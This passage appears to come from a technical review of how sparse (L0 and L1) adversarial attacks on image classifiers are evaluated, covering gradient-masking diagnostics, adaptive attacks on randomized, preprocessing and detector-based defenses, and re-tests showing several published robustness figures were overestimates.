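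| sAT | Sparse-PGD, projected | 80.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 72.0 |
| sAT | Sparse-RS | 73.0 | 59.2 | 47.2 | 35.2 | 19.5 |

Giving Sparse-PGD six times as many pixels reduced sAT's accuracy by only 8.4 points, while the same increase for Sparse-RS reduced it by more than 50 points. The nearly flat accuracy curve under Sparse-PGD suggests that the attack cannot make use of its larger budget.

L1 results can show the same sign of gradient masking over a narrow range of ε. When Croce and Hein raised ε from 8 to 12, robust accuracy under the B&B attack fell by 9 to 20 points on eleven networks but by only 1.3 points on the k-winners-take-all network.

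A curve that falls normally is weaker evidence, because even a poorly guided attack succeeds more often with a larger budget. On the k-winners-take-all network, accuracy under SLIDE fell normally over the same range, from 30.7% to 22.5%, but L1-AutoAttack reduced it to 16.9% at ε = 12, so SLIDE still overestimated robustness. Similarly, an attack that reduces accuracy to zero at a huge budget may still be too weak at the claimed budget.

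### Adding iterations and restarts

If a longer run or a few restarts lower robust accuracy considerably, the original run was too short, and the new one may be too. Restarts are particularly revealing when the gradient is unreliable, because the result then depends on where the attack starts. Going from one run of l1-APGD to five lowered robust accuracy by 9.2 points on the k-winners-take-all network and by 0.5 to 3.2 points on the other eleven networks.

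How much restarts normally help depends on the attack. Ten restarts of B&B lowered the accuracy of one L2-trained network from 42.1% to 32.9%, although Croce and Hein report no gradient masking in that network. A tester diagnosing masking should use an attack that usually gains little from restarts, such as l1-APGD, and also run it on a familiar network for comparison.

An attack may stop improving even though adversarial examples remain. ALMA left 74.5% robust accuracy on the k-winners-take-all network after 100 iterations and 75.0% after 1,000. On sAT, 73.6% of test images survived both versions of Sparse-PGD, only 1.4 points fewer than survived the better version alone. Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS together reduced robust accuracy to 31.9%. Repeating an attack helps only if the new runs search different regions, so a plateau needs to be confirmed with a different kind of attack.

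### Accepting only improving steps

GRS depends heavily on its rule of keeping only steps that lower the margin. To see whether the same rule changes another attack's result, the tester can measure the margin after each of that attack's steps and undo any step that does not lower it. The attack must then choose its next step partly at random, because otherwise it would compute the same gradient at the same image and propose the rejected step again.

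The ablation of GRS in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows what to expect on different networks. The figures are robust accuracies in percent:

| Network | k | Every step | Only improving steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 17.5 | 6.0 |
| L∞, generated data | 20 | 26.1 | 4.6 |
| L2, proxy distributions | 20 | 24.4 | 6.4 |
| sTRADES | 20 | 87.2 | 58.0 |

The rule greatly improved the attack on all four networks, including the undefended one. A large improvement therefore shows that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of full pixel changes, but not that the defense is the cause. The attack's success rate without the rule is more informative. When GRS accepted every step, it still broke most images on the first three networks but almost none on sTRADES.

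A related measurement separates the networks more clearly. The tester divides the rate at which changes proposed with the gradient lower the margin by the same rate for random changes like those of Sparse-RS. During the first 100 steps, this ratio was between 1.2 and 10.8 on 15 of the 17 networks in the preprint, but 0.6 on sAT and sTRADES. The ratio is best measured in these early steps, because by step 1,000 it had also dropped below 1 on three robust ImageNet networks that showed no sign of masking by the defense.

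Both tests judge a step by the margin, so they can miss a defense that distorts the scores as well as the gradients. The gradient can also still help an attack when the ratio is low. GRS reduced sTRADES to 58.0% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for Sparse-RS, and choosing pixels or colours without the gradient weakened an earlier version of GRS on sTRADES. The preprint has no explanation for this, since none of its measurements of single changes on sTRADES favoured the gradient. A tester who finds masked gradients should therefore add attacks that don't use gradients, but keep the gradient-based ones in the ensemble.

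## Adapting the attack to the defense

A standard ensemble attacks every network in the same way, so a defense can withstand it by violating one of its assumptions. AutoAttack and Sparse-AutoAttack assume that a network gives the same scores each time it is run on the same image, that its gradients or scores guide at least one of the attacks, and that any wrong class counts as a success. An adaptive attack replaces whichever assumption fails. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defense works and limited only by the threat model. If the developer later changes the defense, the tester has to adapt the attack again.

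Running an adaptive attack is not enough to show that a defense is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks, yet the new attacks reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The new attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only known techniques. Most of these techniques also apply to sparse attacks, but the size of the pixel changes requires some adjustments.

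### Random defenses

Some defenses draw random numbers for each prediction, for instance to add noise to the image. The gradient from one draw then describes a network that the attacker will probably not meet again. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over n draws. With f_r for the network under random draw r, the attack uses

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(f_{rᵢ}(x′)).

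A sparse attack on a randomized defense has to average over the defense's random draws before it chooses pixels. The attacker submits one image, so the same k pixels must be used for every draw. A tester who chooses pixels separately for each draw and then merges them will exceed the k-pixel budget.

Sparse-PGD needs many draws because its value updates use only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is normally distributed across draws, with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.1. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time, and the average of 100 draws has the right sign 84% of the time.

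Noise also disturbs Sparse-RS, which decides whether to accept a candidate by comparing its margin with that of the current image. Let σ be the standard deviation of the margin in one query and Δ the true improvement. If the attack averages n queries for each of the two images, the measured difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, single queries identify the better image only 56% of the time. Identifying it 95% of the time takes about 136 queries per image, so each step needs 272 queries instead of one.

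A tester who controls the random numbers can reduce the number of queries needed by using the same draws for both images. If ρ is the correlation between the two margins across draws, the variance of the difference becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.9, 14 queries per image are enough.

The attack also has to query the current image again for each comparison instead of storing its lowest recorded margin. If 100 equally good candidates are queried once each, the lowest measured margin will on average be about 2.5σ below the true one, or 1.25 in this example. An attack that stores this value will reject real improvements for a long time. Improvements also tend to shrink as the search goes on, so n should grow. L1 Square Attack and GRS accept changes by the same rule and need the same corrections.

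Randomness can make a defense look too weak as well as too strong. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a generative classifier that misclassified unchanged test images in 5% to 10% of repeated predictions. At a 5% error rate, 100 independent queries of the same image have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one error. An attack that makes thousands of queries and stops at the first wrong answer would therefore appear to succeed on almost every image without finding a harmful change.

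To find changes that worked reliably, they raised the number of random samples inside the model from 10 to 100 during the attack and targeted the only part of the model's score that mattered much. Accuracy under this attack was below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the classifier was tested with its original 10 samples. A tester of a randomized defense should hold each final attacked image fixed, measure how often the classifier gets it wrong on fresh random draws, and compare this with the error rate on the original image. Resubmitting one image until the classifier gets it wrong is a valid attack only if the threat model allows repeated attempts.

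### Steps without useful gradients

If a defense contains a step such as rounding, the attacker can run the real step in the forward pass and use the gradient of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a step that cleans the image, the approximation is often the identity function, which returns the image unchanged.

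The identity can be a poor stand-in for the filter in sparse attacks. A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the nine values around it. If eight of these are 0.2 and the attacker turns the ninth white, the filter still returns 0.2, whereas the identity would let the whole change through. The attacker has to turn five of the nine pixels white to make the output white. A local average is a better stand-in because it rewards changes to neighbouring pixels. Random search should similarly propose small patches, since scattered changes barely affect the scores.

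Sometimes the attacker can remove the step that obstructs the attack. One of the thirteen defenses combined several networks using a series of exponentials and logarithms, which made its gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable operations and replaced the cross-entropy with a margin loss. This brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 20% at an L∞ budget of 0.031, compared with the 57% the developers had reported. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five restarts each, brought it below 5%.

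### Defenses that optimise during prediction

Some defenses solve an optimization problem for each image before classifying it, for instance to reconstruct a clean version. If p is this procedure and f is the classifier, the attacker's objective is to raise the loss L(f(p(x′)), y). Attacking f alone and then passing the resulting image through p tests only whether a change designed for f also works against p and f together.

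If p consists of a fixed number of differentiable steps, the tester can treat them as extra layers of the network and compute the gradient through all of them. If p has too many steps for that, a shorter version can replace it in the backward pass, but the final check always has to use the full procedure.

### The sparse Fourier transform defense

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) proposed a defense against L0 attacks that uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each weighted by a coefficient. A few large coefficients capture most of a small natural image, whereas a change to a single pixel spreads over many coefficients. The defense therefore tries to split the input y into an image with few nonzero coefficients and an error e with few nonzero pixels.

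Let F be the transform, c the number of coefficients to keep and k the assumed number of changed pixels. H_c keeps the c largest entries in absolute size and sets the rest to zero, and H_k does the same for k entries. Starting from zero for both the coefficients z and the error e, the defense repeats

z ← H_c(F(y − e)), e ← H_k(y − F⁻¹z),

where both updates use the values from the previous iteration. The network then classifies the recovered image F⁻¹z. Bafna and colleagues trained it on images compressed to the same number of coefficients, 40 for MNIST and 35 for Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

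For example, suppose an image has four pixels of brightness 0.5 and the attacker turns the first one white. If the transform's first coefficient measures average brightness and c = k = 1, the recovered image is uniform at every iteration, with brightness 0.625, 0.375, 0.531, 0.469 and so on, approaching the original 0.5. The error term converges to the attacker's change to the first pixel.

The paper reports these accuracies in percent:

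| Dataset | Attack | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency map, 15 pixels | 98.7 | 70.6 | 93.5 |
| MNIST | Saliency map, 55 pixels | 98.7 | 31.1 | 77.7 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner L0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Saliency map, 55 pixels | 88.5 | 16.5 | 80.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini-Wagner L0 | 87.8 | 0.0 | 85.7 |

Bafna and colleagues ran both attacks against the network without the correction step, then applied the correction to the resulting images. They acknowledged that existing attacks were not designed to get around their defense, but they considered the defense non-differentiable and so thought it unclear how an attacker would do it. The Carlini-Wagner test also favoured the defense because they gave the defense the number of pixels changed in each image, and because the attack searches for the smallest successful change,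 which even slight processing can undo.

The paper also proves that the recovered coefficients are close to those of the original image. This is not a certificate of robustness because, as Bafna and colleagues concede, a small recovery error can still change the prediction. The theorem does not specify its constants, but taking them from the proof gives the condition 3α√(ck) ≤ 0.19, where α is the largest entry of the transform's matrix. For a 28 by 28 image, α is at least 1/28, so with c = 40 the left side is at least 0.68 even for a single changed pixel. The condition therefore fails at the settings used on MNIST, and the proof gives no guarantee there.

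Tramèr and colleagues found that the defense was differentiable after all. H_c and H_k pass the entries they keep through unchanged, so the whole procedure is linear as long as the selected entries stay the same. The gradient is undefined only where two entries tie for the last selected place. The k-winners-take-all defense selects its largest values in a similar way and misleads gradient attacks, so differentiability alone did not guarantee that a gradient attack would succeed against this defense.

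They rebuilt the correction as a layer in front of the classifier and ran the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on the combination, without modifying the attack further. The attack takes up to 500 gradient steps before deciding which pixels to return to their original values. They ran it untargeted, which was ten times faster than trying every target class but produced larger changes than necessary. The median successful change was 14.8 pixels, close to the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended model.

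The original results are accuracies and the new result is a median, but they can be roughly compared at 15 pixels. If the attack succeeded on nearly every image, as it did in the original MNIST test, then changing 15 or fewer pixels is enough to fool the model on about half of the images. Robust accuracy at that budget is therefore at most about 50%, compared with the 93.5% in the table. The undefended figure comes from a different network, so this comparison could miss a small benefit from the defense. Tramèr and colleagues give no results for Fashion-MNIST.

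The claimed 77.7% accuracy at 55 pixels was implausible even before the new attack, because earlier work cited by Tramèr and colleagues had found that changing 25 pixels of an MNIST digit can be enough to change how people classify it.

Bafna and colleagues suggested starting the recovery from random values if attackers learned to get around the defense, but did not test this. The random start adds no protection if the recovery reaches the same image every time, and an attacker can average over the starts if it doesn't. Rounding the recovered image would remove the gradient, but the attacker could ignore the rounding in the backward pass.

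### Defenses that reject suspicious inputs

If a detector rejects images whose score s(x′) exceeds a threshold τ, the attack has to cause a misclassification and keep the score below τ. Minimising a weighted sum of the margin and the detector score may fail, because a very low margin can offset a detector score that is too high. Suppose candidate A has a margin of −5 and exceeds the threshold by 1, while candidate B has a margin of −0.2 and stays 0.1 below the threshold. With equal weights and the detector score measured relative to τ, A has the lower sum, at −4 against −0.3, although the detector rejects A and accepts B.

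Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. One consistent choice is to minimise

max{m(x′), λ(s(x′) − τ)},

where λ > 0 puts the two parts on a similar scale. It is negative exactly when the attack succeeds on both counts. Sparse-RS can use it directly as its acceptance rule, and a gradient attack can follow whichever part is currently larger.

An attack can also imitate an ordinary image. One detector in the study of the thirteen defenses added noise to each input and rejected it if the scores changed unusually. Its developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks at an L∞ budget of 8/255. PGD had produced images with abnormally high confidence, while minimum-norm attacks had stopped so close to the class boundary that noise changed the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an unmodified image from another class and changed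 the attacked image until its scores matched that image's. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. Averaging the score-matching loss over the noise reduced detection to zero. The developers had also averaged over the noise, but with the ordinary PGD loss, and their attack rarely succeeded.

A sparse attack can minimise the same distance between scores while changing at most k pixels. Matching every score is harder than causing one wrong prediction, especially on an adversarially trained network, so this attack's failure would by itself be weak evidence that the detector is robust.

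### USAD and sparse attacks

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, report almost complete detection of Sparse-PGD and l1-APGD examples on CIFAR-10. USAD compares a batch of images, usually 50, with a reference set of clean ones, rather than judging each image separately. It uses two statistics based on the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer. One compares how widely the activations are spread, and the other compares how they vary when USAD adds slight noise to each image 200 times. USAD combines both statistics and sets its threshold by shuffling images between the batch and the reference set, so that it flags about 5% of clean batches.

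Zhou and colleagues tested Sparse-PGD at 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels and l1-APGD at L1 sizes of 10, 20 and 30. USAD flagged every batch in nearly all of these settings, with a slight drop at the smallest L1 size. But nothing in the paper indicates that either attack was adapted to the detector. For the sparse tests, it gives only the attacks and their budgets and mentions no detector term in the loss. The paper does describe adaptive versions of two other attacks, PGD under an L∞ budget and a Carlini-Wagner attack that minimises L2 size.

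The sparse results therefore show that ordinary sparse attacks leave clear traces in a batch of 50 images, but not that every attack must. The pixel budgets were also large, since ten pixels are enough to make an undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassify almost every image. An adaptive attacker could use the remaining pixels to make the activations look normal.

The L∞ tests suggest how much this could matter. In each adaptive run, the attack tried to lower the statistic under test while raising the cross-entropy. The table shows the percentage of batches flagged at a budget of 4/255:

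| Detector | Images per batch | Ordinary PGD | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 10 | 100.0 | 18.6 |
| Spread only | 50 | 100.0 | 61.4 |
| Noise response only | 10 | 48.6 | 38.8 |
| Noise response only | 50 | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| USAD | 10 | 100.0 | 81.8 |
| USAD | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The spread statistic lost the most, and it had also flagged the most batches in the L1 tests. At an L1 size of 10, it flagged 97.7% of batches on its own, while the noise statistic flagged 23.1%. At a size of 30, the noise statistic flagged only 71.9%. An L1 attacker who hid the change in spread might therefore often escape detection. For Sparse-PGD at 50 and 100 pixels, each statistic flagged every batch on its own, so the attacker would have to suppress both.

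USAD's perfect score against adaptive PGD at 50 images is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the paper's settings, its iterative L∞ attacks ran for only five steps, each a fifth of the perturbation budget. The adaptive loss also subtracts the detector's statistic from the summed cross-entropy, so a higher loss does not always mean a stronger attack. More confident errors can raise the loss even when the statistic rises too.

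The adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 200 steps, and USAD flagged only 44.8% of its batches. The attack's changes had an average L2 size of 0.072, well below the smallest budget of about 0.19 in the paper's ordinary L2 tests. Some of the drop in detection may therefore come from the small changes and not from the detector term. The paper doesn't report a non-adaptive run with the same settings, which would separate the two effects.

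These batches contained only adversarial images. In a separate L∞ test at 8/255, USAD flagged 65.0% of batches with five adversarial images out of 50, but only 5.0% of those with one, the same as its false-alarm rate. An attacker who needs only one success could therefore hide one adversarial image among clean ones. USAD flags batches rather than individual images, so its detection rates can't be converted into robust accuracy. Zhou and colleagues present it as a monitor that complements single-image detectors.

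A sparse adaptive test would give each image its own pixel budget and minimise

Σᵢ max{mᵢ, 0} + λ max{T − t, 0},

where mᵢ is the margin of image i, T is the batch statistic and t is its threshold. Apart from ties, this is zero exactly when the network misclassifies every image and the batch passes. Sparse-RS could minimise it by swapping pixels in one image at a time, with repeated queries to average out the detector's noise. Zhou and colleagues report no such test, so USAD's resistance to sparse attackers who know about it remains unmeasured.

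### Skill and standard tests

The result of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and effort of the person who designs it. Two defenses with the same reported accuracy may have faced very different attacks, so a ranking based on those accuracies would partly reflect differences between the evaluators. Tramèr and colleagues accept this, and conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses.

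A standard ensemble is useful as a minimum test, which is how Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack. Every defense faces the same attacks with the same settings, so the results are comparable, and a defense that fails needs no further examination. A defense that passes may be robust, or it may break one of the ensemble's assumptions. Running the same ensemble again cannot distinguish between these two cases.

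Some of this adaptation can be made routine. Tramèr and colleagues broke the sparse Fourier defense by aiming an existing attack at the complete defense instead of the classifier alone. A standard test can require every evaluation to do the same, to query random defenses repeatedly, and to count an attack as successful only if it also evades any detector. Choosing the loss and stand-in still takes judgment, so an unskilled evaluator can make a defense look more robust than it is. A successful attack is valid evidence against the defense no matter who designed it.

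## Defenses whose reported robustness fell

When later tests lowered a defense's reported L0 or L1 robustness, they rarely needed an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke even the sparse Fourier transform defense with an existing attack, by applying it to the complete defense. In the cases below, a stronger general-purpose attack or a combination of older attacks found adversarial examples that the original test had missed.

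A small fall under new attacks is normal, because every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. At ε = 12, for example, five older attacks combined gave robust accuracies up to 0.7 points lower than L1-AutoAttack did. The falls reported in this section range from 3 to 66 points. Some defenses kept most of their reported robustness, while others lost nearly all of it.

### Five L1 claims on CIFAR-10

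When Croce and Hein tested L1-AutoAttack on twelve networks at ε = 12, they also listed the L1 robust accuracy from the original paper wherever it gave one. Five networks had such a figure:

- AVG and MSD are networks that Maini and colleagues trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes together. AVG, the three-norm network in the earlier tables, trains on one adversarial example for each norm. MSD (multi steepest descent) builds a single example. At each step, it compares the steepest steps for the three norms and takes the one that raises the loss most.
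- Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) also train against the three norms, and use a second network that learns to generate noise for the training images.
- Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) and Xu and Yang (2020) use contrastive pre-training. The network first learns to represent an image and an adversarially altered copy of it in a similar way. Both defenses target L∞ changes.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent and its drop from the reported figure in percentage points. The SLIDE column shows results from a single 100-iteration run with default settings, on the same 1,000 images as L1-AutoAttack.

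| Defense | Trained against | No attack | Reported | SLIDE | L1-AutoAttack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | three norms | 82.0 | 55.0 | 56.1 | 51.9 | 3.1 |
| MSD | three norms | 82.1 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| AVG | three norms | 84.6 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 7.2 |
| Xu and Yang | L∞ | 83.8 | 59.6 | 18.2 | 7.6 | 52.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | L∞ | 81.9 | 81.2 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 66.1 |

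The two L∞-trained networks had the highest reported robustness of the five defenses but turned out to be weaker than the three trained on L1 changes.

### Corrections of three to seven points

On the three networks trained against all three norms, a single run of SLIDE came within 0.2 points of the reported figures for AVG and MSD, and within 1.1 points for the network of Madaan and colleagues. The match for AVG and MSD is unsurprising, since Maini and colleagues' PGD, like SLIDE, moves a few colour values by equal amounts and clips after projecting. The reported robustness fell because the original attacks were too weak. An accuracy near 50% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but different test images are unlikely to explain part of a 3-point fall, because the SLIDE results show that Croce and Hein's images were not unusually hard.

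The next table shows which additions to the test lowered the figures. Each l1-APGD run has 100 iterations.

| Test | AVG | MSD | Madaan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 54.0 | 53.0 | 55.0 |
| l1-APGD on cross-entropy, one run | 50.4 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| The same, five runs | 48.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 |
| Plus five runs on the targeted logit ratio | 46.8 | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Plus FAB and L1 Square Attack | 46.8 | 46.5 | 51.9 |
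| Five older attacks combined | 47.3 | 46.8 | 51.8 |

For AVG and MSD, the first run of l1-APGD accounts for half of the fall, and the restarts and the second loss account for the rest. For the network of Madaan and colleagues, the second loss caused most of the fall. A tester who ran only the cross-entropy version, even with five restarts, would have measured 54.2% and concluded that the claimed 55.0% held.

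The last row shows that existing attacks were enough to find these errors. EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise Attack together came within half a percentage point of L1-AutoAttack on all three networks. Ten restarts of B&B alone reduced robust accuracy to 49.0%, 47.7% and 51.9%. B&B dates from 2019, before any of these defenses appeared at a conference or online in its final form.

Maini and colleagues included black-box attacks in their test, but these did little to prevent an overestimate of robustness. One was the Pointwise Attack, which on its own left AVG with 77.4% robust accuracy and MSD with 72.7% in Croce and Hein's test. Even L1 Square Attack left them with 68.4% and 63.5%. Neither network masks its gradients, so black-box attacks could add little to gradient attacks.

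Madaan and colleagues also gave two different budgets for their reported robust accuracy of 55.0%. Their paper gives ε as 2000/255, or about 7.8, but they told Croce and Hein that the figure belongs to ε = 12. The re-test supports this correction, because the L1-AutoAttack ensemble left the network with 60.6% robust accuracy at ε = 8. If the original attack had reached 55.0% with a budget of only 7.8, it would have been far stronger than the ensemble, yet at ε = 12 the ensemble broke more images than the paper reports.

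A reader who trusted the printed budget of ε = 8 might compare the 55.0% with the result at ε = 8 and conclude that the network is more robust than claimed. They might also compare it with the 51.9% at ε = 12 and conclude that raising the budget by half lowers accuracy by only three points. At the correct budget, ε = 12, the claimed 55.0% is a small overestimate.

Even after the correction, training against all three norms makes a network more robust to L1 changes than training against L2 or L∞ alone, which was these papers' main conclusion. After the re-test, MSD still had 46.5%, while the best of the three L2-trained networks in the same comparison had 31.0%.

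Differences among the three networks are less stable. Madaan and colleagues' network led AVG by one point in the reported figures, but under L1-AutoAttack it led by five points at ε = 12 and only 0.3 points at ε = 8. AVG and MSD were almost equal at ε = 12, but AVG led by two points at ε = 8 and MSD led by two points at ε = 16. Croce and Hein ran only short single attacks at ε = 16.

### L1 figures for two L∞-trained networks

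The robustness figures reported by Xu and Yang and by Kim and colleagues fell by more than 50 points. Croce and Hein do not say which attacks produced the original figures, but their results narrow down the possible explanations for the drop.

They ran nine attacks separately with a small computing budget. On Xu and Yang's network, the six white-box attacks left between 10.9% and 27.8% accuracy. Only two weak black-box attacks came close to the reported 59.6%, with 57.0% for the Pointwise Attack and 66.0% for ZO-ADMM. SLIDE, a gradient attack, left 18.2% when it changed 1% of the colour values per step, but 58.2% when it was badly tuned to change 10%. A weak or badly tuned attack is therefore enough to explain the reported figure.

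The 81.2% accuracy reported for Kim and colleagues' network is harder to explain. On Croce and Hein's version of the network, even the weakest of the nine attacks, ZO-ADMM, reduced accuracy to 67.8%, and SLIDE with the unsuitable 10% setting reduced it to 58.3%. The original attack must have been weaker than all of these or had a much smaller budget than ε = 12.

Confusing ε = 12 with ε = 7.8, as in the paper by Madaan and colleagues, would not be enough to explain the drop, because even at ε = 8, L1-AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 30.1% for Kim and colleagues' defense and 21.0% for Xu and Yang's. A larger error in the budget is still possible, for instance from measuring the change after the network has normalised the image.

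The re-test of Kim and colleagues' defense also used a different copy of the network. Kim and colleagues could not share their original models for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained new ones with the official code. They reproduced both the clean accuracy and the L∞ robust accuracy for two of the three variants, but only the robust accuracy for the third. They tested the third variant because it resisted L1 attacks best, a choice that favours the defense. The result does not strictly refute the figure for the original network, but two networks trained with the same code and with the same L∞ robustness are unlikely to differ by 66 points in L1 robustness.

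The corrected figures are ordinary for L∞-trained networks, two others of which had 8.3% and 4.9% in the same comparison. The reported figures should have looked suspicious. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each colour value by only about 0.03, while an L1 budget of 12 lets some values change completely. It would be unusual for a network that had never trained on such large changes to resist them better than networks that had. The reported 81.2% was also almost 21 points above the best L1-AutoAttack result in the comparison, from the network Croce and Hein trained with l1-APGD.

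### Analysis by Synthesis on MNIST

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2019) proposed a classifier for handwritten digits called Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). It learns a generative model of each digit, which can produce new images of that digit. To classify an image, ABS searches each model for the version of its digit that best matches the image, then predicts the digit with the closest match. A variant, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white.

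The search makes gradient attacks require a great deal of computation. According to Croce and colleagues, each prediction takes 50 steps of gradient descent, repeated 1,000 times, and an attacker would have to compute gradients through all of them. Schott and colleagues therefore used only black-box attacks. For the L0 test, they introduced the Pointwise Attack and ran it with ten restarts, allowing it to change up to 12 pixels.

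Croce and colleagues took that attack's results from the original paper and ran two more attacks on 100 images. They report error rates, which the table converts to robust accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Effort | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise Attack | 10 restarts | 69 | 77 |
| CornerSearch | 50,000 queries | 71 | 72 |
| Sparse-RS | 5 runs of 10,000 queries | 45 | 49 |

Sparse-RS lowered the reported robustness of ABS by 24 points and that of Binary ABS by 28 points. Chance cannot explain drops this large, even with so few images, because the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points if both tests had used separate random samples of 100. But the sample is too small to show whether Binary ABS is more robust than ABS. Binary ABS led by eight points under the Pointwise Attack, and by one and four points under the other two attacks.

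The Pointwise Attack is a minimum-norm attack that starts with an image the model already misclassifies and returns changed pixels to their original values as long as the prediction stays wrong. It may get stuck with just over 12 pixels changed. Unlike Sparse-RS, it uses only the predicted class, so it can't detect when a change brings the model closer to an error without altering the prediction.

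CornerSearch uses the scores and had as many queries as Sparse-RS, but its results were close to those of the Pointwise Attack. It tends to change pixels that do damage on their own, and it doesn't build on a combination that has partly worked. ABS measures how well a whole digit explains the image, so the effect of one pixel may depend heavily on which others have changed. This could explain why CornerSearch did badly, though Croce and colleagues did not test this explanation.

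Croce and Hein found in 2019 that the Pointwise Attack was much less reliable on robust networks than on an ordinary one. On an L2-trained MNIST network at 15 pixels, it left 73.0% robust accuracy, while CornerSearch left 55.4% and the white-box attack PGD0 left 34.0%. The choice of the Pointwise Attack still looked reasonable at the time. On an ordinary MNIST network, it needed a median of 8 pixels, compared with 7 for CornerSearch and 44 for a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner.

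ABS and Binary ABS still resisted 12-pixel changes on 45% and 49% of the images. That is probably a real improvement over an ordinary network, which resisted PGD0's 15-pixel changes on only 3.6%. But none of these tests used the gradients of ABS, or even of a version with a shorter search, so the true figures may be much lower.

### Networks trained with PGD0

Under L0 attacks, reported robustness fell most for networks whose developers trained and tested them with the same attack. Zhong and Liu trained two CIFAR-10 networks against PGD0, one with ordinary adversarial training and one with the TRADES loss. They then attacked both at k = 20 pixels. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, and includes the network trained with l1-APGD for comparison.

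| Attack | PGD0-trained, ordinary | PGD0-trained, TRADES | L1-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.5 | 90.0 | 80.7 |
| SparseFool | 62.8 | 85.1 | 65.4 |
| PGD0 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 39.8 |
| SAIF | 47.9 | 67.9 | 55.6 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 21.6 | 37.9 | 18.8 |
| CornerSearch | 16.5 | 24.1 | 32.3 |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 9.9 | 27.3 | 17.9 |
| Sparse-RS | 2.9 | 4.9 | 25.0 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 2.4 | 4.5 | 16.9 |

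Both PGD0-trained networks look much more robust than the L1-trained one when measured with PGD0, but are much less robust when measured with the ensemble. They also did worse than all eight networks trained against L2 or L∞ changes, whose robustness ranged from 4.9% to 14.1%. Training against few-pixel changes with a weak attack thus gave less protection from those changes than training against another norm with a strong attack.

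Longer runs of PGD0 would not have revealed this, because Zhong and Liu ran every attack for 10,000 iterations or until its results stopped improving. On another network, PGD0 took 750 minutes for 1,000 images, and projected Sparse-PGD took 42 minutes.

PGD0 tends to get stuck on the pixels it picks first, so training on its examples covers only a small part of the changes the budget allows. Small steps probably made this worse. The 2019 training settings, which Zhong and Liu reused, move each colour value by about 0.04 per step on average. When Croce and colleagues later ran PGD0 as an attack, they used steps about 13 times as large, which make it easier to switch pixels.

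Two larger datasets gave similar results. Under the ensemble, PGD0-trained networks kept 1.8% accuracy on ImageNet-100 with k = 200 and 0.0% on traffic signs with k = 600. Projected Sparse-PGD alone matched the ensemble on both datasets, while Sparse-RS left 6.8% and 37.6%, respectively. A better gradient attack was enough to break these networks, so they did not mislead gradient attacks in general.

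### What the 2019 paper claimed

The figures of 56.0% and 61.1% are Zhong and Liu's own measurements. In the 2019 paper that introduced PGD0, Croce and Hein tested their CIFAR-10 network at ten pixels, not 20, and it had a simpler architecture. They also tested it with CornerSearch, so they did not rely on the training attack alone. Their results on 500 images for each dataset were, in percent:

| Trained against | MNIST, k = 15: PGD0 | MNIST, k = 15: CornerSearch | CIFAR-10, k = 10: PGD0 | CIFAR-10, k = 10: CornerSearch |
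|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| L∞ | 60.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 10.8 |
| L2 | 34.0 | 55.4 | 25.4 | 13.8 |
| L0, with PGD0 | 74.6 | 39.8 | 54.8 | 46.0 |

The MNIST results already gave reason to doubt PGD0's figure for the network trained on PGD0. PGD0 was stronger than CornerSearch on the ordinary and L2-trained networks, but 35 points weaker on that one. L0 training beat L2 training by 41 points under PGD0 alone, but by only 6 points when each network was judged by the lower of its two figures. The CIFAR-10 results gave no such sign, because the two attacks differed by 9 points on the L0-trained network, less than on the L2-trained and L∞-trained networks.

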